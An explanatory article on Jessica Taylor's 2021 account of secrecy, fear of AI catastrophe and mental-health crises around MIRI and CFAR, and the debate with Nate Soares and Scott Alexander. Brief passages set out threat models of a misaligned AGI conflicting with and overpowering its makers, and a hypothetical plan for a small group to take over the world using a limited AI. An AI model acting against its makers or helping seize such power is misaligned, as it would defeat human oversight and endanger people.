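# Jessica Taylor's 2021 post on MIRI and CFAR and the debate that followed

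## The people, the organisations and how the post came about

In October 2021 Jessica Taylor published a long account of her time at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, whose staff work on making advanced artificial intelligence safe. She was a researcher there from 2015 to 2017. She described secrecy about research, a pervasive fear that AI would destroy the world, and several mental-health crises, including her own, in the social circle around MIRI and the closely connected Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR).

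Taylor posted her account on LessWrong, the main online forum of the rationalist community, where readers' votes give each post and comment a score. The rationalists are a loose network of people who try to reason more accurately. Many live around Berkeley and regard advanced AI as the most important problem there is. Current and former staff of both organisations replied, disputing some of Taylor's claims and confirming others. Almost everything on record about the events is personal testimony, much of it written four years afterwards.

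### MIRI and CFAR

MIRI began as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and took its present name after its 2012 conference, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Its co-founder and best-known figure, Eliezer Yudkowsky, wrote the Sequences between 2006 and 2009. The rationalist community formed around this long series of essays on reasoning, ethics and AI. LessWrong also began in those years.

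By 2015 MIRI mainly did mathematical research on AI alignment, the problem of building an AI whose goals match what its makers intend. It had seven technical researchers in the autumn of 2016 and a budget of about $1.75 million that year. Nate Soares, who was Taylor's boss, set its strategy.

The staff had an argument that their small group might matter a great deal. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people, could arrive within decades. Whatever goal its builders gave it would only approximate what they wanted, and a capable system pursuing a slightly wrong goal would tend to come into conflict with them. If the system was also far more intelligent than any human, it would probably win. Someone therefore had to solve this problem before anyone built AGI, and in 2015 very few people were working on it.

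In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, Taylor (2021) recalls that she and her colleagues were supposed to produce a formal theory of values, decisions and knowledge, and so develop a safe AI faster than the rest of the world combined was developing AGI. Her colleagues attributed their supposed advantage to "actually trying", which they believed others were not doing.

Anna Salamon, Julia Galef, Valentine Smith and Andrew Critch founded CFAR in Berkeley in 2012, according to EA Forum's *Center for Applied Rationality*. Salamon led it in the period Taylor describes. Its staff ran workshops on avoiding known errors of judgement and forming better mental habits, and helped to run summer programmes for mathematically gifted teenagers. CFAR was very small. A former employee, writing in the LessWrong thread *Zoe Curzi's Experience with Leverage Research* (2021), named six people already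 working there full-time in October 2015.

Outsiders valued CFAR partly as a recruiting channel. In 2016 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy gave it $1,035,000 over two years. Open Philanthropy explained in its write-up of the grant, *Center for Applied Rationality general support*, that it valued the workshops mainly for drawing people towards effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good, and from there towards work on AI risk. CFAR's 2015 summer fellows programme appeared to have found new researchers for MIRI. But Open Philanthropy rated CFAR's management and operations below the standard it normally expected of grantees. After completing a separate evaluation of MIRI, it also substantially lowered its estimate of what recruiting for MIRI was worth, though it remained quite unsure.

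In December 2016 CFAR's leaders made the link with AI explicit. In *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety* (2016) they wrote that efforts to make AI safe lacked good collective thinking more than they lacked supporters. CFAR would therefore focus on helping the small number of people working on threats to human survival to think better, individually and together. One workshop graduate replied that they had been willing to attend partly because CFAR was separate from MIRI, or at least pretended to be, even though the two shared staff and office space.

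Taylor uses "around MIRI and CFAR" to mean a social circle of employees, workshop guests, housemates and friends, with no clear boundary. She concedes that the lack of a boundary makes it hard to hold either organisation responsible for what happened to people in that circle.

### Taylor at MIRI

Taylor finished a master's degree in computer science at Stanford with two job offers, one from Google for machine-learning research and one from MIRI. She had also considered a doctorate. MIRI paid less, but she thought alignment was probably much more important than anything she would do at Google, and she liked the prospect of colleagues who took the ideas in the Sequences seriously enough to organise their lives around them. She knew that some people called MIRI a "cult", but this did not trouble her much at the time because she thought unusual beliefs might still be reasonable.

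On 1 July 2015, MIRI's *Grants and fundraisers* announced that Taylor would become a research fellow at the end of that summer. She would also work with Owain Evans of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute on a $227,212 project on algorithms that learn what people want from their often irrational behaviour.

Her first well-known paper came out that autumn. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduced it with the example of an AI told to make money on the stock market, which might accidentally crash the market because nothing in its instructions counted a crash as bad. An agent that always takes the highest-scoring action is prone to this because that action may be part of a bizarre plan its designers never considered.

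Taylor's alternative was the "quantilizer". It starts from a reference distribution over actions, such as those a person in that position might plausibly take. It ranks the actions by expected score, then picks at random from the top fraction *q*, in proportion to their reference probabilities. With *q* set at 1%, no action can become more than 100 times as likely as it was under the reference distribution. Expected harm can therefore grow by at most a factor of 100 (in general, 1/*q*), whatever the score leaves out. If ordinary human behaviour very rarely causes a disaster, the quantilizer will rarely cause one either, though it gives up some performance in exchange.

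She also helped to solve a problem in game theory. Players who learn about each other from experience can be expected to end up playing sensibly if each starts by giving some probability, a "grain of truth", to the strategy the other really follows. The hard part is finding a set of strategies broad enough to include the best responses of players who are reasoning about the whole set. Taylor, Jan Leike and Benya Fallenstein did this with reflective oracles, imaginary devices that answer questions about what a program will do, even when the program consults the same device. They answer at random when any definite answer would make itself false. The Future of Humanity Institute's *FHI Annual Review 2016* (2016) called the grain-of-truth question a "longstanding open problem". Taylor counts this work among her best, along with her part in logical induction, a method for assigning reasonable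 probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. She writes that the research was "very fun (at least for a time)".

### 2017

In early 2017, opinion at MIRI shifted on AI timelines, the community's term for estimates of how soon AGI will arrive. Taylor places the shift around the time of a conference at Asilomar, California, where another attendee said a "short timelines bug" was going around. A prominent researcher was apparently persuading people that human-level AI was 5 to 15 years away.

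MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy*, written in spring 2017, also describes the shift. It reported that senior staff now thought short timelines more likely than before, partly because of the success of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, and the money flowing into AI. The researchers had not reached a consensus, and their combined estimate still gave a medium-to-high probability that there would be no AGI by 2035. Taylor remembers the leaders saying AGI would probably come in less than 20 years. Both statements can be true, since the leaders may have expected AGI sooner than their staff did on average, but her version conveys more urgency.

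According to the same document, a new line of exploratory research would be kept private until at least late 2017, to lower the risk of hastening AGI. Taylor's complaint later centred on how that secrecy worked inside the office and how it affected her. That spring she was still doing public work, studying with two colleagues whether idealised methods of prediction, which weigh up every possible computer program, might give influence to programs with aims of their own.

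Taylor left MIRI in June 2017. MIRI's *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017), dated 25 July, reported that she and Patrick LaVictoire had left. It also announced four new full-time researchers and the largest donation MIRI had yet received.

Taylor's breakdown came after she had left MIRI. In the original post, she dates a psychotic break (a loss of contact with reality) to October 2017 and says that it involved psychedelic drugs. She then spent one to two weeks in a psychiatric hospital and two more in a halfway house. In her second, longer account, *Occupational Infohazards*, Taylor (2021) puts the onset in September to October, three to four months after she left. That gap matters to her argument because it left time for other influences, which people have disagreed about ever since.

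Michael Vassar was president of the Singularity Institute from 2009 to 2012 and later became a critic of MIRI and CFAR. Taylor talked with him often in 2017 and writes in her second account that nobody gave her more helpful information that year. Scott Alexander is a psychiatrist and the author of the widely read blogs Slate Star Codex and Astral Codex Ten. In a comment on Taylor's post, he linked the crises mainly to Vassar and the people around him. Taylor rejects this explanation.

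### Leverage Research and Curzi's essay

Taylor kept mostly silent in public for four years, largely, she says, because she was afraid. *My Experience with Leverage Research*, an essay about a different organisation, changed her mind. Zoe Curzi published it on Medium on 13 October 2021.

Leverage Research was a Bay Area group led by Geoff Anders, and its early funders included the investor Peter Thiel. Its members studied psychology to change themselves and, through that, the world. Laurenson writes in *The Inside Story Of Leverage Research 1.0* that by 2018 people outside the group were gossiping that its researchers talked about "demons". In 2019 Anders abruptly restructured most of the organisation, and almost all the employees left. An organisation of the same name carried on with different work. Shortly before Curzi wrote, the LessWrong post *Common knowledge about Leverage Research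 1.0* (2021) gathered facts about the original group that people close to it took for granted but nobody had written down in one place.

Curzi wrote as a former member. In the passages Taylor quotes, Curzi says a supervisor told her in confidence that Anders might be the best philosopher who ever lived. She describes a plan for saving the world that depended on young people turning themselves into "Elon Musks", and trainers who did intimate psychological work on people they also lived with or made funding decisions about. She reports symptoms of trauma, a fear that people could plant harmful "subprocesses" in one another's minds, and an unofficial agreement, made on leaving, not to speak badly of the organisation. She writes that it took her years to trust her own judgement again.

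Anders apologised to Curzi on LessWrong. He wrote that what had happened was "in some way my fault" and named arrogance, especially his own, as one of the causes. Someone who had spent a couple of months at Leverage in 2014 vouched in the LessWrong thread for much of what Curzi said about its ambitions and 80-hour weeks, but had not encountered the talk of demons or a non-disclosure agreement. A former member posting as prevlev anon reported a very positive experience and no pressure to take part in self-improvement or experimental psychology.

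Commenters on Curzi's essay soon began discussing how far the trouble extended. Aella, a writer well known among rationalists, commented that the established communities had "excellent norms that prevent stuff like what happened at Leverage". She thought things went wrong when a strong leader, an isolated splinter group and new norms came together. Asterisk's later article *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* gives this view some support. It counts perhaps half a dozen small rationalist groups with very strange beliefs, including Leverage. But the existence of such splinter groups does not show that MIRI and CFAR, which were at the centre of the community, were healthy.

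### The post

Taylor thought Aella's remark was "definitely false" and wrote her post to say so. It was online by 17 October, four days after Curzi's. The post follows the order of Curzi's essay and describes Taylor's own memories alongside each part.

Taylor argues that most of what people found bad at Leverage also happened around MIRI and CFAR at about the same time, between 2017 and 2019. She adds that real features of the setting, such as the secrecy and the belief that a few people's actions might decide the fate of the world, significantly shaped the crises in that circle, including her own. She was a MIRI employee until about the middle of 2017, and her account of the rest of the period relies on what she saw and heard as a member of the surrounding community.

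She qualified her thesis in several ways. She declined to say whether Leverage or MIRI and CFAR had been worse, though many of her readers went on to make that comparison. She warned against blame and scapegoating, since many people, herself included, had contributed to the problem and kept quiet about it. She also doubted that "cult" was a useful word. She argued that ordinary companies can also do serious psychological harm and that high-demand groups have benefits as well as drawbacks, so the details of each case matter more than the label. She was "not sad" to have gone to MIRI instead of Google or a university, and had no reason to think that either would have been better for her mind or her career.

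Taylor published a second account, *Occupational Infohazards*, on 18 December 2021, partly to answer Alexander. In the community's vocabulary, an infohazard is information likely to cause harm if it spreads. She notes in the second account that her first post's score was above +200 before Alexander's comment. By December it had fallen to +61, and his comment stood at +382.

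## Taylor's case that secrecy and fear of AI catastrophe harmed her, and MIRI's reply

Taylor traces her breakdown to the change of mood at MIRI in early 2017. She argues that research became secret once the leaders expected AGI soon, and that the secrecy left her alone with the thought that she might personally help to destroy the world. When she became psychotic that autumn, she believed she was helping to destroy it.

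Nate Soares replied to both of her accounts. He accepted that she was honest but disputed much of what she remembered him saying. His replies, like her accounts, rely on memory, and in the longer reply he answered only the claims that cite him by name.

### How the fear grew

Taylor disagreed with MIRI's leaders about how soon AGI would likely arrive. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, she recalls that people tried hard to persuade her that it was near and that she endangered the world by discussing AI openly, even in general terms. One member of the community told her that if she expected AGI to come late, she must think she was better than Yudkowsky at judging how to reason. When she wanted to write a blog post estimating when AI would arrive, people discouraged her, arguing that a real conversation about this among rationalists would make AI come sooner and therefore be more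 dangerous. She later published similar forecasts and invites readers to judge the danger for themselves.

Her work also involved outcomes worse than extinction. In *Occupational Infohazards*, she lists the examples she encountered. Yudkowsky had written about an AI that pursued the exact opposite of human values, and thought the possibility serious enough to justify specific safety measures. Soares spoke of "hellscapes" that an AI might create if it understood only part of what people value, such as the importance of consciousness. She remembers him drawing a graph on which a badly aligned AI scored about zero, a nearly aligned one below zero, and only an excellently aligned one above zero. MIRI's leaders were also studying mathematical models of agents that threaten and extort each other, and kept the details secret. She concludes that thinking about AI torturing people was part of her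 job, because MIRI expected her to think about AI strategy and her colleagues treated these scenarios as part of it.

One critic in the comments doubted that anyone at MIRI had asked her to picture such things in detail. Taylor agreed that nobody had, but said that the research around her implied it. Soares remembers mentioning hellscapes only rarely, usually after someone else had raised the subject, and then arguing that they were unlikely. He thought that getting an AI anywhere near human values would take so much precision that a project able to do it could probably match them fully. He has since learned that blunt talk of vast disasters might trigger psychotic episodes in people predisposed to them. He finds this a much better reason for toning it down than the one he had heard before, that such talk put off established AI researchers. He does not say that this happened to Taylor, but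 he accepts that the risk she describes is real for some people.

Taylor felt more and more responsible for the outcome. She noted how other people were not up to solving alignment, counted her own special skills, and decided that the job was uniquely hers. During her psychosis she believed that she was intrinsically evil, that she had wrecked large parts of the world with demonic powers, and that she was living in a hell she had made. For several days she was catatonic, afraid that moving would hurt the people near her. She asks whether it is surprising that she came to believe she could destroy everything through "subtle mental movements" after people had encouraged her for more than a year to consider seriously that a blog post could destroy the world.

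Taylor's delusions strikingly resembled her work, which could mean that the work helped cause her psychosis or only that it shaped the content. A MIRI employee who had not overlapped with her pointed out that MIRI's policies may simply have been around her when she fell ill, and so "became a part of the psychosis". He granted that a professionally paranoid workplace would not help someone who was already becoming psychotic. Her account explains well why her delusions took the form they did, but it is weaker evidence that she would have stayed well in another job.

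Taylor also feared for her own safety. She had what she calls paranoid fantasies that a MIRI executive would assassinate her, although she would have bet heavily against it. In the second account she writes that she had "reason to fear for my life". Her main evidence is a rumour she heard from a Google employee that researchers at the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, had once discussed whether killing AGI researchers could be justified, though not as a plan for immediate action. She never heard such a discussion herself. The MIRI employee objected that she treats the rumour as established fact a paragraph later. Taylor replied that a later conversation with someone from MIRI had made her think the rumour was probably true, but she gave no details. She told Soares that her picture of the threats had been "pretty wrong" and had made her more afraid than she needed to be.

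### The secrecy rules

According to Taylor, many researchers moved to secret projects in 2017, and she learned almost nothing about them. MIRI told researchers not to ask each other what they were working on, because the question might force someone to reveal that they had a secret project. They were to talk to Soares instead, and he would connect people with similar projects.

Someone writing for MIRI in a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* confirms that the institute adopted closed-by-default research "years ago", but Soares disputes that he imposed it. He recalls that various researchers wanted to do closed work and then argued at length about whether a project leader could keep the results, the direction of the research, or even the names of those involved private. He says he told a group of them to come to him if they had trouble, mainly to get them back to work. He writes that only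 the defaults had changed and that anyone could still publicise their own research with his full support.

Taylor answered that, wherever the idea originated, she heard the rule at a meeting and it came from MIRI's leadership. She remembers complaining about it and thinks MIRI may have changed it afterwards. She and Soares agree that researchers could hide even the existence of a project and that he acted as go-between. But by his account, she was always free to discuss her own work.

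A friend told Taylor that stopping colleagues from talking to each other was a standard tactic of abusive cults. The critic in the comments rejected the comparison, arguing that cults keep members apart so that they cannot discuss how the group treats them, whereas MIRI's rule covered research and left staff free to discuss MIRI itself. Taylor replied that some of the research was about decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, and that talking about it would have been one way to discuss whether the secrecy made sense. That is a rather indirect way to discuss it, and the critic's distinction is more convincing.

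### Why silence mattered more than the ideas

Taylor says the main problem was not the dangerous ideas themselves but having them in her head while being unable to talk about them most of the time. She compares this to the strain on a spy whose secrets could put other people at risk. She writes that she has since felt healthier and calmer the more she has been able to talk, and that she has not seen her story make anyone else ill.

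The secrecy also made Taylor ask whether she had bad motives and what they might lead to, because she reasoned that keeping information from colleagues makes most sense if they might misuse it. She was still asking these questions when she became psychotic. The best example she can recall of MIRI's leaders looking after her mental health in this respect was a referral to CFAR's Anna Salamon for advice on the psychology of keeping secrets. Taylor never went. She did not trust Salamon to put helping her above political loyalties, and thought the advice would have amounted to learning to "shut up better".

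She extends the argument to two suicides in the wider community, whose circumstances she believes people covered up because they saw them as an infohazard. In one case, a member of a splinter group made her promise secrecy before telling her what had happened. She told a friend anyway, then asked the friend not to pass it on. The critic replied that most people dislike discussing suicide, that neither of the dead was a public figure, and that silence is not the same as concealment. Taylor answered that a "passive distributed conspiracy" of looking away is enough to hide something important. Her example does show one person demanding secrecy about a death, but that person did not belong to MIRI.

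Taylor's most general complaint is that nobody could check whether the secrecy was necessary. By her account, MIRI made extraordinary claims to staff and donors about its own importance. It withheld the information they needed to judge those claims, saying it was dangerous, and withheld the evidence of danger for the same reason. She calls the result a "black hole" at the centre of the organisation, and argues that supporters ultimately had to submit to the leaders' personal authority.

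People can prove they have secret knowledge without revealing it. Taylor gives the example of 15th- and 16th-century mathematicians who won public contests with methods they kept secret. She says MIRI's leaders won no bets and made no persuasive arguments with whatever they knew. The critic thought this was what one should expect from people who believed their knowledge was dangerous. Taylor replied that in that case they should not have expected anyone to believe them. This part of her case depends very little on disputed conversations. If an organisation hides the reasons for its secrecy, outsiders and junior staff can judge that secrecy only by how trustworthy its leaders seem.

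In a post on MIRI's blog about OpenAI, then a new organisation, Soares described himself as excited, although he privately considered its plan to give AGI to everyone "dumb". In 2017 Taylor told him that this was misleading. As she remembers it, he said it was not a lie, because "excited" could describe the strength of a feeling without implying that it was positive. Soares says he had some real hope for OpenAI and was being polite on MIRI's behalf, which he expected readers to realise. He now thinks it was a mistake to publish anything less than fully candid on the blog, and he credits Taylor with seeing this early. The episode gave her reasonable grounds to wonder whether he had also misled his staff about research, though it does not show that he did.

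### The remark about the pieces of AGI

Taylor cites a conversation with Soares as a particularly striking example of the secrecy's effects. She recalls him saying that the pieces needed to make AGI were probably already out there and someone just had to put them together. He would not tell her how, because that would be dangerous, but he encouraged her to work it out herself and said she was able to.

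Taylor had studied machine learning at Stanford, and she knew that designing an AGI was far beyond her. She compares the task to a machine-learning course's final project to produce a workable AGI without any hints. She came to believe that Soares was asking her to pretend to have dangerous knowledge as a condition of joining an inner circle whose members all seemed to have it. If they did have it, any of them could cause a catastrophe by turning bad, and it became urgent to know whether she was bad herself, which connects the conversation to her delusions.

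Soares remembers it differently. He thinks Taylor was arguing that AGI would not arrive in their lifetimes, while he was trying to show her that such confidence required positive knowledge that nobody had. When she did not seem to respond to this, he said in exasperation that, for all anyone knew, the missing insights were already in published papers and only needed assembling. He was making a point about uncertainty and did not think this especially likely.

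He suspects that the encouragement to design an AGI came from an exercise he often recommended. Every six months or so, a researcher opens a blank file and tries to outline a program for a safe AI, ignoring limits on computing power. The attempt will fail, but where the researcher gets stuck shows which problems to work on next. He believes Taylor used to suggest the exercise to job candidates. Perhaps he referred to it in shorthand that she misunderstood. He told her that he had never thought her capable of producing a workable AGI design, that he had never meant to imply he had one, and that he was sorry for the miscommunication.

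Taylor added Soares's denial to her post but maintained that her reading had been reasonable at the time. She appealed to what the philosopher Paul Grice called implicature, meaning what a listener can infer by assuming that a speaker's remarks are relevant to each other. Soares had claimed that the pieces of AGI already existed, and had then set her a task. She argued that the task could support his claim only if her design would work, perhaps after some scaling up and adjustment. AI researchers had already produced plenty of designs that did not work, so another would prove nothing. She concluded that he must have expected her to succeed, and had presumably succeeded himself.

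Her inference holds if he offered the exercise as evidence for the remark, but not if he was recommending it as a way to find gaps in her understanding, since that would not require a workable design. Soares is only guessing at how the exercise and the remark became connected, so the question cannot be settled. Taylor did, however, overstate her inference at first. The critic quoted an earlier wording of her summary, which described MIRI's knowledge of a working AGI design as a "claim" made to her. She later changed it to say that the exchange implied this.

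### Soares's wider reply

In his first, shorter reply, Soares wrote that he thought Taylor was "truthfully reporting her experiences as she recalls them". He thanked her for her research and worried that criticism from a former employer might discourage others from speaking. He also said that a comment by another LessWrong user, orthonormal, more or less matched his own recollections. He recognised several of the conversations Taylor described but felt that she had misunderstood or misconstrued him.

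Soares's example was the "world-saving plan". Taylor had written that he often spoke of the need for a plan to avert AI risk. One version was to have a limited AI design nanotechnology, use the nanotechnology to create a working copy of a human mind in a computer, and so allow a small group to take over the world. Soares said this was his best concrete idea at the time and that he had never had much confidence in it. He wanted every AGI team to think about how its technology might end the period of greatest danger. By "we" he meant humanity, though Taylor may have thought he meant MIRI. She replied that she had not meant that the plan was fixed or that the small group had to be MIRI, and she linked to his correction from her post.

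Soares was more critical of *Occupational Infohazards*, whose claims seemed to him "rooted in truth, but weirdly distorted". Its summary says that MIRI "coerced" Taylor into seeing herself as extremely powerful and likely to do immense harm. Soares believes that people working on AI may have an unusual influence on the future, but not that MIRI's researchers were likely to cause a catastrophe by default. He says he told Taylor more than once that she was free to disagree with him. He knew that his position put pressure on her and tried to counteract it. "Clearly, I failed at this," he wrote. Taylor answered that she was not accusing him of coercing her intentionally. She also told another commenter that a co-writer had supplied this paragraph of the summary, that she could not have written it herself, and that she kept it because it seemed true on reflection.

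Readers can check at least one of Taylor's paraphrases against the original. She wrote that Yudkowsky "explicitly says" that voicing AGI timelines is bad for one's mental health. He actually wrote that the timelines themselves are bad for it, and gave this as a reason why he may be unwise to voice his feelings. Her version is a fair guess at what follows from his words, but he did not say it. If she heard conversations in the same way, her account mixes real remarks with her own conclusions, which is very close to what Soares describes. Soares's memory has gaps too, and he often writes that he does not recall an exchange or can only guess which one she means.

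### Drugs, lost sleep and other causes

By Taylor's account, her breakdown began three to four months after she left MIRI, with a psychedelic trip in Berkeley that was part of an attempt to fix several deep mental problems at once. She did not sleep that night. She went to a family gathering the next day, and after two more nights without sleep she started to hallucinate. Friends looked after her at home for about a week before she went into hospital. She says a medication Michael Vassar suggested for her sleep made the psychosis worse. She also notes that sleep deprivation is a common cause of psychosis and was relevant in her case.

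Outside work, she was also reading about evil and hell, including a book on evil by the psychotherapist M. Scott Peck and a novel with a vivid depiction of hell that she found particularly disturbing. She lists more than twenty people as influences, from Soares and Yudkowsky to Carl Jung and the Buddha. MIRI is one cause among many, and her account does not show how much it contributed.

There is better evidence that she was struggling before she left. Taylor says she had most of the trauma symptoms on Curzi's list before the psychotic break. Soares confirms that she was having "a lot of difficulty" at work, and that they spent extra time together to see whether they could resolve it or would have to part ways. He writes that he would eventually have dismissed her if she had stayed and her research had not recovered. So her distress at work was apparent at the time, though neither of them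 can show that it led to the psychosis.

Scott Alexander had described Vassar as believing that ordinary society is corrupt and traumatising. Taylor replied that her problems at MIRI and CFAR were either normal for professional jobs or unusually severe, and that her critics had to concede something either way. If the problems were normal, then professional work often harms people, as she and Vassar believe. She knows a former senior manager at Google who seems to be in a worse state than she is. If the problems were unusually severe, then MIRI was a worse place to work than a company like Google.

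The critic in the comments called this "a heck of a missing middle", because her problems might have come entirely from outside her professional environment. Taylor had originally described the second option as "the only possible alternative hypothesis". She reworded the passage and replied that she had still experienced the problems at MIRI, whatever else in her social life had caused them. The reworded dilemma is hard to deny, since any set of problems is either unusually severe or not. But it no longer helps her case much, because someone can have severe problems at work and become psychotic for other reasons.

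### Later retellings

Taylor's story later reached readers unfamiliar with this debate. In *The Rationality Trap*, a September 2025 essay in her newsletter AI Panic, Nirit Weiss-Blatt credits a March 2023 Bloomberg feature with giving the wider public a "glimpse" of such experiences. Weiss-Blatt opens with Taylor joining MIRI in August 2015, then writes, "Two years later, she had a psychotic break." She goes on to quote Taylor's belief that she was intrinsically evil. The dates are right, but the sentence about the psychotic break omits Taylor's departure in June 2017, the psychedelics and the nights without sleep, all of which Taylor had publicly described, so the illness appears to follow directly from the job.

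## Scott Alexander's claim about Michael Vassar, and the answers to it

Taylor traced her breakdown, and others in the same circle, largely to conditions around MIRI. Scott Alexander thought that most of the people who became psychotic had a connection to Michael Vassar, and that she had left this out. His comment on *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* changed how many readers saw her account.

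### Alexander's comment

Alexander calls the people around Vassar "Vassarites". He says they believe ordinary society is hopelessly corrupt, conformist and traumatising, and try to "jailbreak" others from it through hard conversations that break down a person's sense of self, and sometimes through a lot of psychedelic drugs. He says they also made people paranoid about MIRI and CFAR, and that the mixture of drugs and paranoia often produced states close to psychosis, which they took as a sign of success. By his account, it occasionally produced full psychosis, and they then discouraged treatment because they thought psychiatrists were especially corrupt.

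Alexander applied this to the cases in Taylor's post. Besides her own, she had counted at least three psychiatric hospitalisations in the circle around MIRI and CFAR, and she conceded that some of the people involved had worked for neither organisation. Alexander wrote that most of these people, maybe all, were involved with Vassar or with the Zizians, as outsiders call a small group around a blogger known as Ziz. The group had broken with MIRI and CFAR. He considered it an offshoot of Vassar's circle, though he expected both groups to deny this. He thought MIRI and CFAR were connected to the cases mainly because Vassar's circle recruited from their social network.

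Some of Alexander's evidence was public. Ziz had blogged about her conversations with Vassar. Taylor had written that psychosis "doesn't have to be a bad thing" and could be a form of exploration with enough support from other people, and she had cited R. D. Laing, a psychiatrist known for similar views. Alexander thought this attitude had a lot to do with the cases. He also pointed out that Ziz and Taylor had each tried to form a group opposed to CFAR after talking to Vassar, and did not believe this was a coincidence.

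Alexander cautioned that he lacked hard evidence for all these points and that, as a psychiatrist, he was "obviously biased". He believed that Vassar was honest and did not cause psychosis on purpose, and he knew many clever people who had worked with Vassar and stayed well. He saw no need to ostracise Vassar, except perhaps from sensitive settings full of vulnerable people. His main advice was to say no if anyone in the circle offered drugs along with a talk about how corrupt the world is. But he had already banned Vassar from meetups of his blog's readers, partly for these reasons. He publicised the ban so little that the organiser of an online meetup in 2021 invited Vassar to speak, apparently without knowing about it.

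### What Taylor had left out

In her post, Taylor had named Vassar as someone she was "collaborating with" in 2017 and who discussed the strengths and weaknesses of people including MIRI's and CFAR's leaders. She had also disclosed that her breakdown involved psychedelics, but not that Vassar spoke to her during the breakdown and suggested the medication that made it worse. Readers learned this from *Occupational Infohazards* two months later.

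By Taylor's account, Eliezer Yudkowsky and others called the omission an oversight so large that it was misleading. She answered that she had mentioned Vassar's criticisms, and that anyone who comes to see a group as harmful will have talked to its critics first. That is true, but the criticism was still fair, because she had asked readers to trace several people's illnesses to their social surroundings, and Vassar was a prominent part of hers. In the discussion of her second account, she admitted to a "political motive" for not wanting Vassar, a friend, singled out as the cause. She did not think he was a primary cause, but said the motive had probably made her write more like a lawyer.

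Taylor's first post lost more than two-thirds of its score after Alexander commented, but his comment cannot explain the whole fall. The post drew more than 500 comments, and several people separately objected that it had taken attention away from Curzi and Leverage. One reader noted that 154 votes had produced a score of 59, so many people had voted each way.

With Taylor's consent, LessWrong's staff tried a different voting system for comments on her second account. They explained in *Experimental Two-Axis Voting* that readers could cast one vote on a comment's overall value and another on whether they agreed with it. One reader thought a post about the suicides and psychoses of named people was the wrong place for an experiment. A staff member replied that threads like this one tended to go badly under the old system. Few voters had witnessed the events, and one reader said he cast no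 agreement vote where two people remembered something differently, because he had no inside information.

### People who wrote about their own psychoses

Zack Davis, a friend of Vassar's, thought he was probably one of the people Alexander meant. Davis had a psychotic break in February 2017 and wrote that Vassar "had nothing to do with causing" it. The two talked and corresponded a lot between 2017 and 2020. Vassar occasionally recommended cannabis or psilocybin, and Davis always refused because of his psychiatric history. Davis searched his emails from Vassar for the word "jailbreak" and found nothing.

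Davis also quoted a message that Vassar sent him on 9 October 2017, asking how similar Davis's breakdown had been to Taylor's. "We really don't want this happening so frequently," Vassar wrote. The message is one of the few pieces of written evidence from the time, and it counts strongly against the idea that Vassar regarded full psychosis as a success. It is weaker evidence about his view of milder states, and Taylor confirms that he thinks some mental states partway towards psychosis help people do intellectual work.

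Devi Borg mostly blamed her own "very casual drug use", and said even Vassar had told her off for it. According to Taylor, Borg says he encouraged her to take fewer drugs.

A third person described a larger but indirect role for Vassar. They had little direct contact with him and had heard about him mostly through others, but he became central to the person's delusions. At one point they tried to regain stability by giving an imagined Vassar influence over their thoughts, and got much worse. The person also listed severe physical and mental stress among the causes, and the strain of concluding that humanity was heading for an apocalypse. They did not directly blame Vassar but thought his intense way of challenging people's picture of reality could harm some of them.

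One commenter, who had worked with Vassar on a failed political project in New York and later left the circle, was more hostile, writing that Vassar "induced mental damage in me" while also teaching them true things. They attributed most of the damage to other causes and did not report psychosis.

These accounts are first-hand, whereas much of Alexander's is not. But nobody can directly observe what caused their own psychosis, and Davis and Taylor were Vassar's friends and had reason to defend him. Alexander told Davis that he disagreed with him even about Davis's own case. Still, the testimony undermines the simplest version of the charge, that Vassar talked people into taking drugs that made them psychotic. Davis refused the drugs, Borg says Vassar discouraged her drug use, and Taylor says she was taking psychedelics before she talked extensively with him.

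### Whether the circle discouraged treatment

Taylor's own case offers some evidence on this. She writes that the friends looking after her at home decided, in communication with Vassar, to send her to a psychiatric institution. Her detailed timeline is more complicated. During her week at home, a friend noticed that she was breathing abnormally and called an ambulance, and the hospital treated her and sent her home. Later somebody phoned her parents, who arrived the next day and took her to the emergency room. When a critic asked about Vassar's part, Taylor said she believed he was in the chat thread where her friends made the decision, but that she was not sure.

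So her friends did turn to hospitals, though it is unclear how much Vassar had to do with it. Another commenter remembered that people in Vassar's circle often brought up how bad involuntary commitment was, for no apparent reason. The commenter thought that anyone in the circle who became psychotic would already distrust psychiatry and anyone who turned to it for help. A group could plausibly discourage treatment this way without ever advising against it. Taylor says that she feared being committed, but she does not say that she got the fear from Vassar.

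Taylor and Alexander came closer to agreeing on this point after they discussed it. She had read him as saying that talk of "auras" and "demons" was itself a psychiatric emergency, and he explained that he meant psychosis. She agreed that it made sense to treat her condition as an emergency by the time she was losing sleep. He agreed that when someone first has strange thoughts, others should talk with them about how worrying the thoughts are and what would justify treatment, instead of demanding treatment at once.

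### Which cases belong together

Alexander's explanation depends on who counts as part of Vassar's circle, which has no clear boundary. One commenter described it as an informal scene with shared ideas and no institution, and someone who identified as a member agreed. Someone who had lived with Vassar had never seen a formal group but called him an important connector among friends. In a network like this, it is easy to find a link to Vassar after someone falls ill.

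Taylor says she has heard of two former MIRI employees who became psychotic between 2017 and 2021 and had not been talking much with Vassar or Ziz. She does not name them, so outsiders cannot check this. If she is right, Vassar's influence cannot explain every case, though it could still explain most. She adds that most or all of the people involved had also talked a lot with Anna Salamon and admired Yudkowsky's writing about how to organise one's mind. She thinks one could blame either of them just as plausibly.

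The case for including the Zizians is weaker. Ziz's group had practices of its own, such as trying to put one half of the brain to sleep at a time. When asked, Taylor said Vassar's friends had done nothing similar and that her own lost sleep came from anxiety. One reader of her second account agreed that leaving out Vassar seemed misleading but thought Alexander was overconfident about Vassar's connection with Ziz. In 2025 prosecutors charged people linked to Ziz's group over killings in California and Vermont, which had no connection with Taylor.

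One commenter had heard a rumour that drugs Vassar recommended had caused a violent incident Taylor mentioned. Two people who looked into the incident at the time found no evidence of drugs, and the commenter later agreed that none were involved.

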